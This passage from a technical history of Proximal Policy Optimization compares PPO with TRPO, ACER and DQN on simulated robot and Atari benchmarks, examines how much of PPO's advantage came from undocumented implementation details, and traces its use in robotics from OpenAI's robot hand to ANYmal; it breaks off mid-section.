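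$L^{\text{VF}}$ is the value network's squared prediction error. $S$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and the entropy bonus helps keep the policy exploring. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two more hyperparameters, and they bring back some dependence on the scale of the reward. If the engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the ratios at which clipping begins stay the same, but the policy term grows tenfold and the squared error grows a hundredfold. The old $c_1$ then gives the value network too much influence over the shared layers, unless the program rescales the rewards.

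### The version with a KL penalty

Schulman and colleagues also describe a form of PPO without clipping. It subtracts a penalty from the surrogate:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_t \Big( w_t \hat A_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)$$

Since no single weight $\beta$ suits every problem, PPO adjusts it during training. The user sets a target for the KL divergence, and PPO measures the actual divergence after each round. If it is more than 1.5 times the target, PPO doubles $\beta$, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, PPO halves $\beta$. If the user multiplies the rewards by ten, three or four doublings increase $\beta$ by about the same factor. Schulman and colleagues report that the starting value of $\beta$ hardly matters and that the results are not very sensitive to the constants 1.5 and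 2.

OpenAI presented the penalty version first. It described the later clipped version as a simplification because that version needs neither the penalty nor the adjustments to it.

### The first test

The first experiment compared these forms of restraint on seven simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer, Walker2d, a reaching arm and two pendulums. Schulman and colleagues ran each setting three times on each task, for a million steps per run. They scored each run on its last 100 episodes, scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on that task got 1, then averaged each setting's scores over its 21 runs.

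| Restraint | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

With no limit on the policy update, the average score was worse than that of a random policy, mainly because of very poor results on HalfCheetah. Every type of limit fixed this. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ scored best, but this is only moderately strong evidence that one setting can do well on several tasks, since there were few tasks and two of them were pendulums.

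Scores in the table varied by 0.12 across the settings for clipping and by only 0.06 across those for the adaptive penalty, so the table does not show that clipping is the form least sensitive to its setting. The two rows are fairly comparable, even though the targets for the adaptive penalty cover a factor of ten and the values of $\varepsilon$ only a factor of three. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the policy, so a tenfold range of targets allows roughly a threefold range of movement. With three runs per task and no error bars, a gap of 0.06 may also be noise.

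Another surprise is that the fixed penalty, with $\beta = 1$ or $\beta = 3$, did almost as well as the adaptive penalty, which the paper introduces because a fixed weight is not enough. Perhaps the rewards in these seven tasks, or the ways the program handles them, are too similar to expose the problem. The experiment also held the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs constant, so it does not show how sensitive PPO is to them.

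### PPO against TRPO

Schulman and colleagues then compared PPO, using $\varepsilon = 0.2$, with tuned versions of TRPO and four other methods on the same seven tasks. PPO did better than the others on almost every task. The paper gives only curves, but *Benchmark*, a results page from the reinforcement learning library Tianshou, lists approximate scores read from them. It also lists scores from Baselines, OpenAI's released code, and from Tianshou's own programs, which had ten runs per task. All the scores are for a million training steps.

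| Task | 2017 paper: PPO | 2017 paper: TRPO | Baselines: PPO | Baselines: TRPO | Tianshou: PPO | Tianshou: TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,800 | 0 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 5,784 | 4,471 |
| Hopper | 2,330 | 2,100 | 2,400 | 2,200 | 2,609 | 2,046 |
| Walker2d | 3,460 | 1,100 | 3,510 | 2,350 | 3,589 | 3,827 |
| Swimmer | 108 | 121 | 111 | 95 | 67 | 41 |
| Reacher | −7 | −115 | −6 | −5 | −4.1 | −5.1 |
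| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 | 910 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 8,000 | 200 | 7,350 | 7,000 | 9,231 | 8,435 |

PPO beats TRPO on most tasks in all three comparisons, so it probably does learn somewhat more from a million steps. But the large gaps in the 2017 paper mostly disappear in other implementations. TRPO scored about 200 points on the double pendulum in the paper and about 7,000 in OpenAI's own code, and its HalfCheetah score rose from about 0 to 1,350. The TRPO implementation in the original comparison seems to have been weak. Tianshou warns against using its table to rank implementations, because their hyperparameters and scoring differ, but comparing PPO with TRPO within each implementation is still useful.

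PPO was not necessarily faster than TRPO. In Tianshou's tests, a million steps took 24 minutes with PPO and 7 minutes with TRPO. PPO spent 85% of its time on updates and TRPO 27%. Each gradient step takes little compute, but PPO takes hundreds of them on a batch for which TRPO computes one update. The two programs also used different numbers of parallel simulations, so the ratio would differ in other setups.

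At DeepMind, Heess and colleagues (2017) ran PPO across many parallel workers, using the adaptive penalty rather than the clipped objective. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* compares this version with TRPO on a two-legged walker, a humanoid and a reaching task that required memory. PPO matched TRPO's performance, and its training took less wall-clock time as they added workers. It was also more convenient for networks with memory because it needs only gradients. They then trained simulated bodies to jump over hurdles and gaps.

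Heess and colleagues describe TRPO as an established, robust algorithm that needs little parameter tuning, and they found "little difference in robustness" between it and PPO, so they did not choose PPO for its tolerance of tuning. After a coarse search, they did use the same learning rates for PPO on all three test tasks. But on the obstacle courses, results for the humanoid varied considerably from seed to seed and tended to depend on the reward, the exploration strategy and the initial weights.

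The 2017 paper does not compare PPO with DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions. In Tianshou's tests on nine tasks, PPO scored higher than DDPG on five, lower on three and the same on one. DDPG scored twice as high as PPO on HalfCheetah but much lower on Walker2d and Humanoid. It also took 2.9 hours for a million steps, about seven times as long as PPO.

### Atari: ACER and DQN

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on Atari games with two other methods that train a policy and a value network. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) is close to the plain policy gradient. Actor-Critic with Experience Replay (ACER) adds a replay buffer and corrections for data collected by older policies. They trained each method on 49 games for 40 million frames, or 10 million steps, with three runs per game.

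| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won on average score over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Games won on score in the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

The first measure reflects learning speed and the second the quality of the final policy, so PPO learned faster and ACER usually finished ahead. In some games, one algorithm won by a huge margin. PPO ended at 9,929 points in Kangaroo to ACER's 50, while ACER ended at 37,802 in Gopher to PPO's 2,933. A2C and ACER had hyperparameters tuned for this benchmark, but the paper does not describe how PPO's were chosen, so the result cannot show that PPO needed less tuning. OpenAI objected to ACER because it was "far more complicated" for a marginal gain.

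*SLM Lab* (Keng, Graesser and Cvitkovic, 2019) compared PPO with DQN, which Schulman and colleagues had not done. It tested the algorithms on 62 Atari games, using a single code library and 40 million frames for each algorithm. PPO scored higher than plain DQN on 59 games, and higher than a stronger version of DQN, with double Q-learning and prioritized replay, on 43.

That looks decisive, but their DQN was a weak one. Its replay buffer held 200,000 steps instead of the usual million, and its last hidden layer had half the usual number of units. Keng and colleagues themselves blame these two changes for the games on which their DQN fell short of published results. Tianshou compared the two algorithms over the same number of frames on seven games:

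| Game | Keng and colleagues: DQN | Keng and colleagues: PPO | Tianshou: DQN | Tianshou: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81 | 443 | 134 | 283 |
| Enduro | 437 | 1,926 | 998 | 1,099 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,175 | 2,350 | 2,325 | 1,699 |
| Pong | 18.5 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| Q\*bert | 5,494 | 13,460 | 11,620 | 12,342 |
| Seaquest | 1,185 | 1,715 | 3,214 | 1,035 |
| Space Invaders | 451 | 797 | 948 | 1,641 |

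In Tianshou's tests, PPO scores higher than DQN on five games, but on three of them (Pong, Enduro and Q\*bert) the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Each algorithm therefore has two clear wins. DQN does even better in other implementations. CleanRL's *Deep Q-Learning (DQN)*, the documentation of another code library, reports 367 points on Breakout and 6,673 on Beam Rider after 10 million steps, compared with 275 and 1,590 for PPO in the 2017 paper.

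So PPO and plain DQN seem about equally sample-efficient on Atari at this length of training, and results depend more on the implementation and the game than on which of the two algorithms is used. This is a good result for an on-policy method, but it does not show that learning a policy is better than learning action values. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) removed DQN's replay buffer and target network, normalised the network's layers and trained on many games in parallel. On ten Atari games, this method learned from fewer frames than PPO and reached higher scores, in 1 hour instead of 2.5.

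### The default settings

Schulman and colleagues used separate hyperparameter settings for the seven small robot tasks, for Atari, and for a demonstration in which a simulated humanoid ran, chased moving targets and got up while cubes hit it.

| Setting | Small robot tasks | Humanoid demonstration | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per actor in each round | 2,048 | 512 | 128 |
| Actors | Not listed | 32 or 128 | 8 |
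| Epochs | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 4,096 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | Adjusted to a KL target | 0.00025, falling to 0 |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | Not listed | 0.1, falling to 0 |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Value coefficient $c_1$ | Not needed | Not listed | 1 |
| Entropy coefficient $c_2$ | None | Not listed | 0.01 |

Only $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the same throughout. Within each family of tasks, the same settings worked on many different tasks, including 49 very different games, so PPO did not have to be retuned for each one. But moving from robots to Atari meant changing almost every setting except $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. Some of TRPO's settings had also varied between tasks, but its limit $\delta$ had not.

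PPO needed the most help with the humanoid, where the learning rate was adjusted according to the measured KL divergence, so clipping alone did not control the size of the updates. The randomness of the humanoid's actions also followed a preset schedule, with their standard deviation falling from about 0.5 to 0.2 during training. On the small robot tasks, the policy learned the standard deviation.

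Two years later, Keng and colleagues still used separate settings for Atari and robots. They kept the $\varepsilon$ values from the original PPO paper, 0.1 for Atari and 0.2 for most robots, but lowered $\lambda$ to 0.70 for Atari, well below the range that had worked best with TRPO.

### Why OpenAI made PPO its default

OpenAI had already adopted PPO as its default reinforcement learning algorithm when it announced the method in July 2017, citing PPO's "ease of use and good performance". It wrote that PPO was much simpler to implement and tune than methods with comparable results, and that PPO balanced this simplicity against the amount of data it needed.

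The experiments support the claim that PPO performs well, though the size of its lead over TRPO is somewhat uncertain. The core algorithm is also simple, adding only about 140 lines of code to an ordinary actor-critic method in Keng and colleagues' library. The evidence on tuning is weaker because none of the published tests measured how much tuning PPO needed compared with TRPO or ACER. OpenAI's researchers may well have known how much it needed from daily use, but outsiders could not check.

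With the announcement, OpenAI publicly released code for parallel versions of PPO and TRPO, along with trained policies for the simulated robots. It then added a version of PPO for graphics processors, which ran about three times as fast on Atari as the earlier version.

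## 2017 to 2022: how much of PPO's advantage came from implementation details

The PPO code that OpenAI released did more than the paper described. Among other things, it rescaled the rewards, gave the networks special initial weights and lowered the learning rate during training. Other policy gradient methods, including TRPO, could use most of these steps too. Over the next five years, several research groups tried to find out how much of PPO's advantage came from such implementation details and how much came from clipping.

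### One algorithm, several programs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran three public implementations of TRPO on the same tasks with nominally the same hyperparameters. The table shows average scores after two million steps, with standard errors over five runs, and also includes OpenAI's implementation of PPO.

| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
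|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original 2015 code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab library | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI's code | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| PPO, OpenAI's code | 2,201 ± 323 | 2,790 ± 62 |

OpenAI's TRPO, the version that Schulman and colleagues had compared with PPO, was the best of the three TRPO implementations on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, PPO beat it by about 2,000 points but beat the original TRPO code by only 262, less than PPO's own standard error. Some of the variation has causes other than hidden details. In at least some of these comparisons, the two older implementations used larger batches, and rllab's predicted values with a linear function instead of a neural network.

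Chance also affected the results. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, even though the algorithm was the same. The first PPO experiments had used three runs per task.

PPO was very sensitive to the size of the policy network. With two hidden layers of 64 units it scored 2,790 on Hopper, but with layers of 400 and 300 units it scored 61. On HalfCheetah its score fell from 2,201 to −1,180. OpenAI's TRPO scored 2,909 on Hopper with the larger network, slightly more than with the smaller one. The KL divergence of PPO's updates was 33.5 times as high on average with the larger network, although the clipping range was still 0.2, so clipping had evidently not kept the new policy close to the old one.

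### Nine details in OpenAI's code

Engstrom and colleagues found nine implementation details in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions. Several of them also involve clipping, but "clipping" on its own below means clipping probability ratios.

| Detail | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Applies a version of PPO's clipping to the value network's predictions |
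| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running measure of their spread |
| Initial weights | Uses orthogonal matrices, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards outside a range such as −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalisation | Gives every input a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 |
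| Observation clipping | Cuts off inputs outside a range such as −10 to 10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between network layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the combined gradient of both networks if it is longer than 0.5 |

Reward scaling keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards, $G_t = \gamma G_{t-1} + r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of these sums. If an engineer multiplies every Humanoid reward by ten, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the networks train on almost the same numbers as before. This largely prevents changes in reward size from upsetting the balance between the policy and value terms. Reward scaling doesn't depend on clipping, so TRPO or the plain policy gradient could use it just as well.

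The initial weights affect how the robot behaves before it has learned anything. OpenAI's code makes the weights in the policy's last layer very small, so the average torques start near zero in every posture. Annealing the learning rate matters more towards the end of training, when the policy is less random and updates have to be smaller to be safe.

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test every combination of the first four details, 16 versions of PPO in all. They trained each version on Humanoid and Walker2d with several learning rates and five seeds per rate, and kept the rate with the best average score. Reward scaling, the initial weights and annealing all had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores. Value clipping did not help.

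### Giving TRPO the same details

In the next experiment, Engstrom and colleagues separated the effect of the implementation details from that of the algorithm by training PPO and TRPO with and without those details. Each average comes from at least 80 runs, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with details | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
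| PPO without details | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO without details | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |
| TRPO with details | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |

Researchers usually compared PPO with the implementation details to TRPO without them. On Hopper, PPO leads that comparison by 470 points. Adding the details to TRPO closes 423 points of the gap, and removing them from PPO closes 371. On Walker2d, PPO leads by 501 points. Adding the details to TRPO closes about half of that gap, and removing them from PPO closes all of it. On Humanoid, adding the details to TRPO puts it well ahead of PPO, and removing them from PPO closes 60% of the gap. By either measure, the details account for at least half of PPO's lead on each task.

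Engstrom and colleagues conclude that implementation details matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. This is true of the largest effects they measured on each task. The choice of algorithm still makes a difference, though neither is better overall. When both use these details, PPO scores 242 points higher on Walker2d and TRPO scores 224 points higher on Humanoid, and the confidence intervals do not overlap in either case.

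TRPO beat PPO on Humanoid, but the two algorithms were not tuned equally. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and let its KL limit change during training, but they ran PPO with OpenAI's standard combination. A similar search might have improved PPO. The scores are also low. A Humanoid that stands still for a whole 1,000-step episode earns about 5,000 points, so even a policy that scores 1,030 probably falls after about 200 steps. The experiment compares how quickly the algorithms begin to learn, and the order could change with longer training.

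### Why clipping does not limit the update

Every probability ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so clipping does not affect the first gradient step. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and on how steep the objective is. If the step raises a good action's ratio from 1 to 3, clipping then removes that action's gradient but does not reverse the change to the policy.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to reproducing OpenAI's results, gives an example. PPO's Atari code divides pixel values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Without this scaling, the KL divergence exploded on the first policy update.

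After clipping has removed a sample's own gradient, gradients from other samples can still push its ratio further out in later steps. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) also note in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that optimisers with momentum carry over part of their earlier gradients, so a ratio can keep moving in the same direction. In a count across a million samples, the overall gradient pushed in the wrong direction in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every robot task, and on three of the tasks more than 30% of the ratios ended up outside the range.

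Wang and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence can grow without limit even if the ratios of the sampled actions stay within the clipping range. Suppose the old policy chooses among three joystick moves with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the first move appears in the batch for this screen. An update might change them to 0.4, 0.599 and 0.001. The ratio of the sampled move is still 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.5, which is 150 times the limit TRPO used in its original experiments.

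Even so, PPO's updates are often moderate in practice. When Engstrom and colleagues measured them on Humanoid, using the best settings they had found, the largest ratios regularly fell outside the clipping range, but the average KL divergence stayed small compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07. The clipped objective does not guarantee this, so the learning rate and other optimiser settings must be responsible for much of it. With the implementation details, the KL divergence peaked about halfway through training and then fell, whereas without them it tended to rise throughout.

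Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) found in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* that the ratios kept growing as they added more epochs (passes through the same batch). On the four-legged Ant, the best clipping range was 0.9 to 1.1, but the actual ratios ran from about 0.007 to 4.5, even with a falling learning rate.

OpenAI's teaching documentation, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, warns that clipping can still leave the new policy too far from the old one. The accompanying code therefore stops updating the policy for the rest of the round once the average KL divergence between the two policies passes a threshold.

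### Does clipping save tuning?

Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping but kept the implementation details. This table compares this version with standard PPO and gives the best learning rate they found for each policy.

| Task | Score with clipping | Score without clipping | Learning rate with clipping | Learning rate without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 |
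| Hopper | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 806 (785–827) | 831 (798–869) | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

The version without clipping did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid, perhaps slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d. It also had an advantage, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of implementation details on each task, while standard PPO kept OpenAI's combination. These results show that PPO can get good scores without clipping, but not that clipping is useless.

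Wang and colleagues, however, found that performance fluctuated dramatically and training failed on all their robot tasks when they widened the clipping range to 0.4–1.6 or removed clipping altogether. They used OpenAI's PPO code, so missing implementation details cannot explain why the wider range failed.

The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues found that the best learning rates in their search were 5 to 7.5 times smaller without clipping than with it. Wang and colleagues seem to have kept the settings that suit ordinary PPO, which would make the unclipped updates too large. The same thing probably happened in the first PPO experiments, where removing every limit without changing the learning rate produced a worse average score than a random policy's.

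If so, clipping mainly lets PPO learn with larger steps that would otherwise ruin the policy. This could make tuning much easier, because a user who sets the learning rate several times too high may still get a policy that works. The best clipping range in the search was 0.2 on all three tasks, which is consistent with easier tuning, although the best learning rate still varied by a factor of 2.7. In the same search, the best KL limit for TRPO without the implementation details ranged from 0.04 on Walker2d to 0.13 on Hopper.

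However, neither experiment directly measured how well PPO tolerates different settings. That would require training PPO with and without clipping over the same grid of learning rates, with the same implementation details, and comparing how each version performs across tasks with its best single setting. The best settings for unclipped PPO did vary a lot between tasks, with a gradient limit of 0.1 working best on Walker2d and 4 on Hopper. But nobody searched over these settings for clipped PPO, so we don't know whether its best values would have varied as much.

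It is also possible to get this benefit without clipping. Sun and colleagues removed clipping and ended each round early if the ratios differed from 1 by more than 0.25 on average. They used this threshold on every task, whereas they tried many clipping ranges for PPO and kept the best. Their method still outperformed PPO by a large margin on four robot tasks, including Ant and Humanoid, with five runs per method. It was sensitive to the threshold, but one value worked well across tasks. Adding a KL-based stopping rule to ordinary clipped PPO also helped considerably on several tasks. Even so, most users still prefer clipping, according to Xie and colleagues.

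### How copied code spread the details

A guide published in the ICLR Blog Track expands the list of details to 37. Thirteen apply to every task, nine to Atari, nine to continuous actions such as torques, five to networks with memory, and one to actions that combine several discrete choices. Some are easy to miss. For example, OpenAI's code sets a small constant in the Adam optimiser to 0.00001. The PPO paper does not mention this value, and users could not change it through the program's settings.

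Another detail is advantage normalisation. Before each gradient step, the code subtracts the minibatch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards by ten therefore has no effect on the policy's part of the objective, provided the advantage estimates also grow tenfold. Any policy gradient program could get this robustness to reward size from a line or two of code, though a user might credit PPO for it. Later experiments, including one that trained 250,000 agents, tested how much each kind of normalisation contributes.

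OpenAI kept revising its code until January 2020. ICLR Blog Track collected scores for these versions and for later libraries:

| Program | Breakout | Pong | Beam Rider | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 paper | 275 | 20.7 | 1,590 | 2,250 | 1,750 |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 114 | 13.7 | 1,299 | 2,316 | 1,669 |
| OpenAI, January 2020 | 409 | 20.6 | 2,628 | 2,449 | 2,149 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 398 | 21.0 | 3,397 | 2,410 | 5,819 |
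| CleanRL | 402 | 20.4 | 2,131 | 2,685 | 1,683 |

OpenAI's 2020 PPO code scored more than three times as much on Breakout as its 2018 code. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL built their programs to match the 2020 version closely, and all three score about 400 on Breakout. By the guide's rule of thumb, a PPO program that cannot reach 400 probably lacks some of the details. The scores agree less closely on HalfCheetah, but we cannot determine why from the table, because the libraries used different versions of the simulator and trained for different lengths of time.

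Developers sometimes copied steps whose origin nobody could explain. For example, in Atari games that wait for the player to press the fire button, the code presses it automatically at the start. According to conversations reported in the guide, people at OpenAI and DeepMind did not know where this step came from.

The default settings also came to differ from the published ones. On Atari, the code made four passes through each batch instead of three, and on robot tasks it lowered the learning rate to zero over the course of training. Someone who ran "default PPO" from one of these libraries in 2021 was using code that OpenAI had revised for more than two years and tested on the standard games and robots. Even if it worked at the first attempt, others had already done some tuning. TRPO's users benefited less from such work. Engstrom and colleagues report that the TRPO programs used for comparison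 lacked these implementation details, although the one that Henderson and colleagues ran did have normalised observations and tanh activations.

Not every implementation of PPO included all of these details. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO from OpenAI's code and four popular libraries on 56 Atari games. Three of the five implementations beat human players in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. Hundal and colleagues inspected the code and traced the gaps mainly to differences in implementation. When they repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, two of the three results they checked were reversed. Language model training also had its own hidden implementation details, which *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu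 and Von Werra, 2024) documented from OpenAI's 2019 code.

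## 2018 to 2022: cheap simulation makes PPO the standard in robotics

The early PPO experiments used only simulated robots. From 2018, researchers also used PPO to train policies for physical robots, but still trained them in simulation. PPO discards its data after every round, which matters little if a simulator can produce more within seconds. Fast simulation may therefore explain PPO's success in robotics, regardless of how much tuning PPO needs.

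### From simulation to a physical robot

A policy that works in simulation often fails on the real robot, because the simulator gets friction, masses and delays slightly wrong. Engineers call this the reality gap. *Domain randomization* narrows it by training the policy in many versions of the simulation, each with different physical properties. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real robot.

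At OpenAI, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. At the start of each simulated episode, their program drew new values for many properties, including these:

| Property | Range, relative to the standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
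| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |

The program also added noise to the measurements, delayed some of the motor commands and pushed the block with small random forces. The policy network had a memory, so it could adapt to the particular block and hand. After the hand had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from this memory, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

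They then tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or completed 50 rotations.

| Policy | Median rotations | Average rotations |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations, with memory | 13 | 18.8 |
| All randomizations, no memory | 3 | 4.6 |
| Physical properties not randomized | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomizations | 0 | 1.1 |

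Randomization narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but did not close it. The best policy in the table had a median of 50 rotations in simulation, while its results on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50.

Randomization made training much slower. Without it, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours to generate and learn from. With it, the policy needed about 100 years of experience and 50 hours to reach the same performance. OpenAI ran the simulations on 6,144 processor cores and the learning on 8 graphics processors (GPUs). A single real hand would have needed a century of continuous practice to collect that much experience, and the hand in the laboratory broke repeatedly.

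Domain randomization makes the trained policy robust to changes in physics. Whether PPO itself is robust to the choice of hyperparameters is a separate question.

### One program for a hand and a video game

OpenAI trained the hand with code it had developed for OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map for about 45 minutes, and at each step the policy chooses among thousands of possible actions for each hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019.

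Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same PPO implementation "without any modifications" and reported that PPO needed little hyperparameter tuning. They also noticed almost no instability in training, although they show only one seed per experiment. In 2019, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, moved on to a harder task with the same training framework. The three projects used these settings:

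| Setting | Hand with block | Hand with Rubik's cube | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discount γ | 0.998 | 0.998 | About 0.998 to 0.9998 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 to 0.0001 | 0.00005 to 0.000001 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.0025 | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| Average uses of each sample | About 2 | 3 | 0.8 to 2.7 |

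The clipping range and λ were the same throughout and matched the values Schulman and colleagues used for small robot tasks. The block project also kept their learning rate of 0.0003, although its minibatches were 3,200 times as large. This is good evidence that some of PPO's settings work on very different problems.

The code could also handle both discrete and continuous actions. The researchers gave each of the hand's 20 joint commands 11 possible levels, which worked much better than continuous commands. A PPO policy can sample each joint's level separately, so it needs only 220 probabilities, whereas DQN would have needed an output for each of the $11^{20}$ combinations.

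OpenAI Five used a much lower learning rate, however, and Berner and colleagues adjusted it and other hyperparameters during the ten months of training, often when progress had levelled off. The run was too large to compare settings systematically, and they do not claim theirs were optimal. In the last days before a tournament in August 2018, they repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. OpenAI Five lost both its games there, and the team concluded that people under time pressure should not choose hyperparameters.

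They had considered other policy gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies early in the project, and PPO was the first to show any progress. That suggests PPO was easy to get started with, although they do not report how much effort they put into each alternative, and PPO was already their employer's default algorithm.

The Rubik's cube project also used tuned settings. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy learned to turn them with one hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of randomization ranges. Their program starts with a single simulation calibrated to the real hand. It sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and counts how many turns and flips the policy completes. If the average over 240 trials is at least 20, the program widens the range, and if it is 10 or less, the program narrows it.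 On the earlier block task, training this way produced an average of 13.3 rotations on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for manually chosen ranges and the same training time.

Training for the cube took several months on 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores, during which the team also changed the simulation, the network and the hyperparameters. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of experience, compared with 40,000 for OpenAI Five. With sensors inside the cube, the best policy completed a sequence as long as a full solution in 2 of 10 trials, and at least half of it in 6. With cameras alone, it never completed the sequence and got halfway in 2 trials.

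An algorithm that worked without careful tuning was valuable in these projects because each run took so much computation. Trying ten learning rates on the fully randomized block task would have occupied more than 6,000 processor cores for about three weeks. PPO's reputation for working on the first attempt may therefore have mattered more at OpenAI in 2018 than it did later, when simulation took little computation.

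### ANYmal learned to walk with TRPO

Not everyone had switched to PPO. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with TRPO. They wrote that TRPO "requires almost no parameter tuning" and used its default parameters for every policy.

ANYmal's motors contain springs and are hard to model, so the researchers recorded them for less than four minutes and trained a small network to predict their torques. They combined this network with an ordinary simulation of the robot's rigid parts. The combined simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and TRPO could learn from about 250 million steps in four hours on a personal computer, without a large cluster.

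With these policies, the physical ANYmal robot followed speed commands more accurately than with the best existing controller, broke its own speed record by 25% and got up after a fall. A leading robotics laboratory thus reported that TRPO needed little tuning in the same period that OpenAI praised PPO for this. Ease of tuning is therefore a weak explanation for why PPO replaced TRPO.

The ANYmal project still required a lot of tuning outside TRPO's parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues chose the discount factor separately for each task. They also had to design and adjust the cost function, which is the reward with its sign reversed. This took about two days for walking and running. It took about a week for getting up, largely because safety concerns such as violent impacts were hard to express as a cost.

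### Thousands of robots on one GPU

Most robot simulators at that time ran on the CPU, while the neural networks ran on the GPU. The program had to pass data between them at every step, which can take far longer than the GPU's own calculations. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) introduced an NVIDIA simulator that keeps both the physics and the learning on the GPU. It reported training 100 to 1,000 times faster than simulating on the CPU and training on the GPU.

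Two of Isaac Gym's developers, Nikita Rudin and David Hoeller, also worked at ETH Zurich, where researchers had run the TRPO experiments on ANYmal. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they and their colleagues used Isaac Gym and PPO to teach ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. They give no reason for choosing PPO over TRPO.

Each round of training went as follows:

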